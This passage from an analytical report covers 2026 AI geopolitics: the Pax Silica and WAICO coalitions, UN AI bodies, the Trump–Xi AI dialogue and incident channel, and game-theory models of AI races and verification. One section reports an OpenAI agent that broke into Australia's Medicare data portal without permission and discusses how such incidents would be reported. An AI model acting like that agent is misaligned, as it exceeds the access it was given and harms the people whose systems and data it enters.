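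The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate which ones are risky, and speed trusted cargo through customs. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it on August 12 and closed applications eight days later. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm a winner. The system might catch diverted chips, but the best-known smuggling cases involve Southeast Asia, so it would have to expand well beyond Panama to help much.

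Members may also face problems at home. The Philippines signed in April, and the partners plan a 4,000-acre industrial hub there for chips and AI. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that farmers' groups fear losing land to the hub and that tens of thousands of people were protesting against it when the ten governments signed in San Francisco. In May the head of the Philippine agency that owns the site said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its personnel, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

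### The program to export the American AI stack

Pax Silica is mainly about what goes into AI, while a separate American program promotes sales of the finished technology abroad. A July 2025 executive order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-center equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomatic help and federal financing, such as loans and loan guarantees. A ministry that wants an AI system for its hospitals could then buy one package, partly on American credit, instead of dealing separately with Nvidia, a cloud company and a model developer.

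The diplomatic counterpart is the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which Helberg launched at the June summit. Its signers favor "trusted technology ecosystems" and light regulation. By August, 35 countries had signed it, ten more than had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, perhaps because it requires even less of them.

On June 25, Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). That day, Anthropic's two newest models were still switched off worldwide because of the June 12 order. The timing was awkward because the United States was asking partners to build on American technology in the same month that they saw how quickly they could lose it.

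Price is the other difficulty. In the Atlantic Council forecasts by Brooking and colleagues, Tess deBlanc-Knowles warned in January that China's free models and focus on practical uses could win the country much of the world market. But buyers don't have to get all their AI technology from one country. A foreign government could buy American chips and download Qwen to run on them, much as Airbnb has done. Nvidia would still make a sale, though OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

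### China's response

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of a large market.

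The point about cost is fair, since new refineries and factories outside China would duplicate some that already exist. The appeal to openness is less convincing, because Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's chips and in 2025 tried to control exports of some foreign-made magnets. The US and Chinese governments both defend open trade mostly in the parts of the supply chain where they are strong.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

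China proposed its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xi Jinping announced it the next day at the World AI Conference and called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

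Twelve of the 29 signatories are in Asia and ten are in Africa, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The rest include Russia, Serbia and Belarus in Europe and Brazil, Venezuela and Cuba in Latin America. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and four others signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). By November, China's Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). This is a self-published account of a ministry briefing, but its figure is consistent with the earlier signings.

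WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. Its founding agreement is a treaty that sets up an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, and its members commit to following the purposes of the UN Charter. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO's aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Nothing in that description suggests that the agreement limits what members may build or sell.

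The organization is also barely operating. Countries that sign a treaty like this usually have to ratify it before it binds them. China's legislature ratified it in November, and the ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that few if any other members had done so. Guo also said China would now work to get the organization physically running.

The World AI Cooperation Organization appeals to developing countries partly because it offers practical help. Guo promised practical cooperation and "capacity building", which usually means training officials and engineers and helping with equipment. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making progress with this in Southeast Asia and presents itself as speaking for countries "left behind in the AI race". Developing countries can also join as founders, whereas they joined earlier Western-led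 efforts late or not at all.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. His attendance and comment made it harder to dismiss WAICO as a Chinese club, though he also said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI.

The benefits of WAICO membership depend heavily on China, the only named member with several companies near the frontier. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models, and it is unclear whether WAICO's members would be exempt. Pax Silica's members were in a similar position in June.

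### The United Nations and the India summit

The UN set up two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarize the evidence on AI's risks, benefits and effects, without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all 193 member states can discuss that evidence and their own policies.

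In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Paraguay joined Pax Silica four months later. The United States came nowhere near blocking the panel, but the panel's main weakness is that its experts rely on published evidence, while the most important evidence about frontier models is often held by American companies, which have no duty to share it with the UN.

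The Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July, about a week before the WAICO signing. The United States and China each recommended, in effect, the policy that suits their own companies. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

On November 23 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The Dialogue's next meeting, due in New York in 2027, is an obvious place to work on it. The deadline is tight. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, but its members already agreed on most things and accepted no known limits on their AI. A framework with independent oversight would need the consent of the two governments whose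 companies it would oversee, and one of them voted against even a panel of scientists.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February, was another gathering open to both sides. Britain began the series of summits in 2023, and this was the first held in a developing country. The United States and China both endorsed its voluntary closing declaration. India also used the occasion to join Pax Silica, the American coalition, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

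| | Pax Silica | WAICO | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 25 signatories by August 2026, including Japan, India and Germany; ten of them signed in San Francisco | 38 founding members by China's count, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | All 193 UN members in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel |
| What is binding | Nothing; both declarations are political | A treaty, ratified by China, with no known limits on AI | Nothing; the panel reports and the dialogue debates |
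| What members gain | A chance at American-backed projects and a say in the working groups, but no promise of chips | Training, technical help and a founder's role | Shared evidence and a hearing, whatever other groups they join |

### Countries that join more than one

Many middle powers are "joining everything" rather than choosing sides, according to a September report by CSIS, as cited by Science and Technology Daily. Kazakhstan, the clearest case, joined Pax Silica in late June, and three weeks later its AI minister was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Singapore, one of Pax Silica's original seven, is also listed as a WAICO member, although China's Foreign Ministry did not name it among the signers in July. The Dutch government's list of Paris Call signers, posted five days before the San Francisco signing, includes Japan and the United Kingdom.

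Joining several groups is easy because none requires much of its members. Kazakhstan can sell minerals to American partners and send engineers to train in Shanghai without breaking any commitment either side has made public. This could change if Pax Silica's security group agrees on common rules for keeping technology away from "hostile actors". Members might then have to say whether Huawei is one, and a country with Huawei equipment in its data centers would find it harder to stay in both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

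Pax Silica membership has not brought the benefit many countries probably want most, reliable access to American chips and models. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. The next day BIS released the rule that requires special licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and the WAICO founders Brazil and Indonesia. BIS presumably treated these three countries alike, despite their quite different alignments, because it was looking at smuggling routes. The Biden administration's abandoned framework tied chip access to a country's standing with Washington, but Pax Silica has no such provision.

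A country's own assets seem to matter more than which groups it joins. The United Arab Emirates made its AI partnership with Washington in 2025, before it joined Pax Silica, and Saudi Arabia made a similar one without appearing on Pax Silica's membership list. Both had energy and capital to offer. Britain learned of the December cryptography findings through intelligence ties that are much older than either group. Panama is getting the cargo project because of its location. If the Philippine official's account is right, Manila could refuse an American demand about its own land and still keep the project.

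Countries without such assets have less to trade, and WAICO's training and the UN's open meetings may be worth more to them than joining a supply-chain coalition. But they should not expect membership to protect them from the next American or Chinese restriction. A middle power inside Pax Silica could ask for that protection directly, for example by requesting a written promise that Washington will give notice before it cuts off chips or models already in use. The working groups are the natural place to ask, and members have the most leverage now, while Washington still needs their help to start the groups.

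## The three Trump–Xi summits and the AI dialogue

While other governments were joining coalitions, the United States and China discussed the dangers of AI directly. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On AI, the meetings produced a government dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also produced an understanding about military AI that only the American side seems to have described.

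### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

The two governments had tried a dialogue before, when their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss AI's risks and governance. President Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in San Francisco six months earlier. No second round followed. The talks stalled after Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

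Biden and Xi got further on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment covers only that decision, not the AI systems that might detect a missile launch or advise a president who has minutes to respond. It also has no way to check compliance. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, so they probably gave up little by making the promise. But it gave later negotiators wording that both governments had already accepted.

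### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On the way home, he told an interviewer that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Neither government published an agenda. Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit, and its *Forum* describes the new channels as having "uncertain promise".

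Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University points out that this moved the subject from military rivalry to a threat both governments face. It was a sensible place to start, because a criminal group that used AI to attack the financial system would hurt both countries.

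However, the aim is hard to reconcile with China's open-weight models, which any non-state actor can download. To keep these models from criminals, Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing them, and neither government announced any such plan.

Bessent also said that the United States could discuss AI because it was ahead, and that it would put "U.S. values" into its best practices and spread them to the world. China had no obvious reason to join a dialogue on those terms, though its officials may have thought his remarks were meant for an American audience.

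American officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether the presidents had discussed chips. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said Nvidia's H200 chip had not come up, then said it had. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. If Beijing shares that view, Washington will find it hard to keep export controls separate from discussions of safety.

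### From Beijing to Washington

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments planned AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks took place the weekend before the summit, during an eighth round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

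Bessent represents the United States on AI partly because he leads the American side of the trade talks, and partly because David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March. Beijing does not seem to have named anyone to lead its side of the AI dialogue. The most likely choice is Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks.

This arrangement has a practical advantage, because the trade negotiators meet often and know each other. But it makes finance and trade officials responsible for AI safety, and they don't test models or command armed forces. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

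By September both governments were under pressure to act. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that this would require cooperation between the United States and China. At first, Trump called fears that AI could threaten human existence a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

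### The two September texts

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last day, and China published its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, followed by the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
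|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

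The wording matches so closely that negotiators probably settled it together. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments count the talks before the summit as the first.

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", but China's official text still uses "AI". Chinese officials may have accepted the new term only for American documents, or may never have accepted it.

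If SI is just a new name for AI, the difference is harmless. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might not have covered anything that has happened so far. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence at the later Shenzhen meeting but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

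Neither government's published text defines an incident. The Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but neither text includes that threshold. It is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

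The Chinese list ends with a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This could be just as relevant to AI, because if an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake, a military commander would need to know before a treasury secretary did.

The two presidents still differed on how far to go. Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against AI misuse. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

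### Bessent's agenda and the November session

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries.

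This agenda is more specific than the September texts, and broader than the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described in May. Exchanging test methods is probably the easiest item to carry out, since neither side would have to reveal how its models performed. But some methods are sensitive in themselves. For example, a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid shows which attacks its authors think would work. The two sides could start with less dangerous subjects, such as how to detect an agent that ignores its instructions.

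Seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent was still saying that the two governments would establish the channel. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session in November.

The silence suggests that there was none, because China did publicize a similar meeting. Its Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, another body the two presidents had set up, held its first meeting by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The governments may still have held a private session on AI, or they may count the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange.

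### Shenzhen: what is in writing and what officials said

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. China published a written account of the meeting, while the American account of what the two leaders agreed on AI comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent said afterwards.

| Point | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi | China's written account, as Xi's own view |
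| The two sides agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump | Spoken remarks |
| Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | Television interview on November 20 |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one agreement between the two presidents, to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. It attributes the line about human control to Xi and does not indicate that Trump agreed. It does not mention military decisions.

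Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile. He said the two sides had agreed on guardrails, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. He may have meant that the two governments should restrain themselves without regulating companies, but he gave no details, so it isn't clear what he thought he had agreed to.

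Bessent made the most important claim, in two forms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

These are very different commitments. Both countries' warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. If the rule covers any military decision, it might forbid an AI version of such a gun. If it covers only major operations, an AI system could choose individual targets throughout a battle, as long as a person had ordered the attack. The narrower version seems more likely, since neither government announced changes to its weapons.

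"Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike, watching the system with the ability to stop it, or only setting its goal at the start of the day. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump and Xi did issue a joint declaration that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, but the three-way meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) describes the meeting's results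 as concerning energy and nuclear risks.

Bessent was with Trump on the trip, so he was well placed to know what the presidents discussed. He may have been reporting an understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made Xi's general remark about human control sound firmer than it was. China could end the doubt by confirming the agreement in a sentence, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2024.

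### The Medicare breach as a test of the channel

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

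The planned channel would not have helped Australia, because it would connect only Washington and Beijing. But suppose the channel had already existed and the agent had broken into a similar portal in China.

It is unclear whether this would trigger a warning. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, and a breach with minor effects might not qualify. It would probably also fall short of the national security threshold the Americans proposed in September. Yet Beijing would surely want to know that an American AI system had entered a government computer without permission, even if it did little damage, because the next incident could be serious. A threshold based on behavior would catch early incidents that one based on harm would miss, but it would also produce many more messages.

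The published terms also don't settle who would send the warning. OpenAI runs the agent, so it would normally be the first able to find out what had happened. It would have to tell some part of the US government, perhaps the Commerce Department or an intelligence agency, and somebody there would have to decide to tell China. The September texts commit only the two governments. They don't require companies to report incidents, and they name no office to receive reports or send warnings.

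On speed, Bessent promised only that the two sides would warn each other "promptly". The total delay has four parts:

delay = time to detect + time for the company to report + time for the government to decide + time to send

A direct US–China line would shorten only the last step, when one government alerts the other, and the Australian case suggests that most of the delay comes earlier. Canberra learned of the breach 9 to 17 weeks after it happened, depending on the exact dates, even though Australia is a close American ally and officials in Washington could have called their counterparts at any time.

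The hardest question is what the message would reveal. To contain the damage, China would need to know which system the agent had entered, whether it was still active and what it had copied. China would also want to know how the agent got in, but the answer might expose a flaw that American intelligence could use, or show what OpenAI's newest models can do, so Washington would probably share as little as possible.

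It could be valuable to send even a minimal message that the intruder was a malfunctioning AI agent and that no American spy had sent it. Without one, China might treat the breach as an attack and respond in kind. Bessent said the dialogue should prevent this sort of misunderstanding.

But Chinese officials would have no good way to check the message. An intelligence service caught inside a Chinese network would have a strong reason to blame a runaway AI agent. China could ask for the agent's logs, which record what it did and why, but the company could edit them, and genuine logs would reveal a lot about how the model works. Beijing would have to judge the message largely by whether earlier warnings had turned out to be true.

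If a criminal in Brazil downloaded the Chinese model Kimi and his copy broke into an American hospital, Beijing and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, might never find out. Bessent's description covers incidents involving a country's own models, but it leaves unclear whether a copy run by a stranger still counts as China's. The channel works best for models that stay on their developer's servers, as most of the leading American ones do.

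### Whether the talks matter

The optimistic view is that regular contact is useful even before it produces rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who have already met are more likely to believe each other in a crisis, and the two governments would at least have a channel for discussing a new incident.

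Some commentators compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that line in 1963, after their messages had traveled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. It had no verification, and the arms race continued, but they still used it to avoid misreading each other's fleet movements, for example during the 1967 war in the Middle East. By that standard, the AI channel can be useful without precise thresholds.

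However, a line is useful only if someone answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel also has a difficulty that the Moscow line did not, because a company may learn of an AI incident long before its government does. Governments controlled the nuclear weapons, so they knew when they had moved them.

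Skeptics can point out that the two governments have committed to little. They have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for giving a warning or a way to verify warnings. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 also began with a meeting between governments, and it lapsed within a year. Bessent described the military agreement in an interview where he also said that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

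The skeptics' other main evidence is the rule on overseas data centers, which Washington released three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs as a test of the improved relationship. But the timing can also support the optimists, because Beijing threatened countermeasures and then went ahead with the meeting, where Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks have so far survived a comparable provocation, although Beijing was hosting the summit and had other reasons not to cancel.

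The dialogue's lack of content is a better reason for doubt than the new chip rule. Rivals can compete over chips and still want to avoid an accidental conflict, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But they need a working arrangement to avoid one, and by early December the two governments had not announced that the channel was open. They could make progress without much trust by naming the offices at each end, sending a test message and agreeing on a few examples of incidents that each would report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

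## When rival states coordinate: the cases compared

In 2026 the United States and China kept a truce over rare earths and agreed to talk about AI risks, but they settled nothing about chips or AI models. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain the difference. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

### A race between two states

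Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back on advanced AI or race. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second state races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so in a single round both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call an AI pause unrealistic are usually assuming something like it.

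Suppose racing can also cause a catastrophe that reduces each side's payoff by 20. The probability is 6% if one state races and 10% if both do, so each side's expected loss is 1.2 or 2, respectively.

Lone racer: 4 − 1.2 = 2.8

State that holds back while the other races: 1 − 1.2 = −0.2

Both race: 2 − 2 = 0 each

A state now does better by holding back if its rival does (3 against 2.8), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (0 against −0.2). Neither side gains by changing course alone, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

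Which of the two they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3.2q − 0.2 and racing is worth 2.8q, so restraint is better only when q is more than one half. Verification matters because it can raise q. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

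The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss is below about 16.7, racing is always better, as in the first game. Above 25, holding back is better even against a rival that races. Between those figures, holding back is better only if each government is confident enough that the other will do the same. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one of them puts the loss at 10, it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts the loss at 20 will then race as well.

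*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a richer model of a race to superintelligence. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is achievable, a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing while the rival keeps racing makes sense only when the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. In some cases the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower still sees a chance to overtake.

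Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as large, which would make a pause more plausible. But much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes.

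A government might also reject the idea that both sides gain from mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who are always careful expect 59 points each. Two who are always careless expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance that their carelessness ruins them. Mutual care is better only if that chance is above about 13%. A government that thinks the risk is lower than that has no reason to negotiate a slowdown.

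### How quickly cheating comes to light

Rivals meet again and again, so a state that cheats today may lose cooperation later. Return to the first game, without the catastrophe, and suppose that both states hold back until one discovers the other racing, after which both race for good. Restraint lasts if

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T is the payoff for racing while the other side holds back (4), R is the payoff for mutual restraint (3), and P is the payoff when both race (2). L is the number of rounds before the other side detects the cheating. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. The right-hand side is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1/2.

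δ must be at least 0.50 if cheating is discovered after one round, and at least the fourth root of one half, about 0.84, if discovery takes four. If each round lasts three months, a four-round delay means cheating goes undetected for a year. A leader who expects the race to end within two years will put little weight on later rounds, so slow detection is especially harmful when governments think a decisive advance is close.

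The time available for detection may also shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because its progress slows as there is less left to copy. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program that starts in month 24 would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to find it sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 that cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement.

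At the start of the pause Gan models, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Gan stresses that the dates depend on invented payoffs and monitoring costs, so they don't predict how long a treaty would last.

The comparison between close and distant rivals is more useful. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement holds at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. By the public measure, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind in December 2026. Such a small gap makes an agreement harder, although China's much smaller stock of chips makes one easier.

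### Five conditions for coordination

Four conditions follow from these games. The first is a danger that both governments believe in. It could be something less than human extinction, such as a criminal attack on the banking system, if both thought it likely and damaging enough.

Coordination is also easier with few actors. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, Charlie Andrade counts about two dozen organizations at the AI frontier in the two countries, compared with 50,000 exporters in the trade that American controls failed to restrain in 2019. If each participant independently keeps its word with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do falls from 81% with two participants to 12% with twenty.

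The third condition is that each side can see the other cheat, and soon enough to respond.

The fourth is that cooperating has little effect on relative power, which is true of a hotline but not of a shipment of chips. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state that values its own capability minus some multiple, ψ, of its rival's. Applying the same idea to the catastrophe game means subtracting ψ times the rival's payoff from each state's own. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3ψ and racing alone is worth 2.8 + 0.2ψ, so restraint survives only if ψ is at most 1/16. A modest wish to stay ahead can therefore undo an agreement that would leave both sides better off, though the exact figure means little because the invented payoffs leave such a small margin.

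The fifth condition is that the topic can be kept separate from trade, so that a tariff dispute doesn't end the talks. This condition comes from diplomatic experience rather than from the games.

### The eight cases scored

In the table, "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point. The two sides are Washington and Beijing in most rows, but Washington and the Dutch government in the European row, where they disagree over ASML's machines.

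| Case | Shared danger | Few actors | Visible cheating | Small effect on power | Separable from trade | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | 1.5 | Licensed by Washington, limited by Beijing, halted by Nvidia |
| Chips rented abroad | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | Washington acted alone |
| Access to American models | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 2.5 | Washington acted alone |
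| Rare-earth controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | A truce, extended to January |
| Chinese models and chips | Partly | No | No | No | No | 0.5 | No agreement |
| Europe (ASML) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 3 | Dutch controls tightened in steps, with a dispute over the rest |
| Rival groupings | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | 2 | Many signatures, few obligations |
| Trump–Xi talks | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2.5 | A dialogue, and a channel not yet announced as open |

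These scores are judgments made by people who already know the outcomes, so the table can suggest explanations but can't test them. Some scores are debatable. In the rare-earth case, for instance, the shared danger is the economic damage each government had just threatened to do to the other. Still, the scores fit the outcomes fairly well at both ends. The two highest-scoring cases are the ones in which governments gave something up, and the two lowest-scoring cases produced nothing.

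Whether an issue can be separated from trade is the worst predictor of coordination. The rare-earth truce, the firmest deal of the year, was entirely a trade deal. The AI talks went through trade negotiators, and the Shenzhen meeting also covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions, according to BigGo Finance. Trade gave each side something to offer the other. Linking AI to trade probably makes a deal easier to reach but also easier to break, and the first effect was more visible in 2026.

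The rare-earth case also contradicts the power condition. The measures that the two governments suspended could have badly harmed either country's industry. The truce may have held because each side suspended measures that could do comparable harm, which would mean that the balance of the effects matters more than their size. Selling H200s, by contrast, adds computing power on only one side.

Having few actors was not enough to produce agreement on H200 sales or access to American models, which a handful of companies and two governments could have settled. Dozens of states did sign the rival groupings' texts, which required little of them.

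States seem to promise more when others can easily check whether they comply, but ease of checking seems to be a weaker predictor of whether they will talk. A suspended export rule is easy to check because a government that revives it has to tell its exporters, but nobody outside a military headquarters can see whether a person took part in a decision. The AI talks could begin without verification because they have so far produced almost no commitments to check.

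The model-access case scores as high as the Trump–Xi talks but led to no coordination with China. The power effect explains part of this. Whether a government needs the other's consent, a condition missing from the list, may explain another part. Washington could switch off an American model or restrict an overseas data center by itself, but it couldn't get refined rare earths that way. Each government also depends on the other to warn it about accidents in the other's laboratories.

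### What verification could rest on

A limit on AI training would need far more checking than a hotline would. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: making sure known data centers obey the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Chip counts are the most promising basis for verifying an AI agreement, because so few companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips because searching for secret data centers looks difficult.

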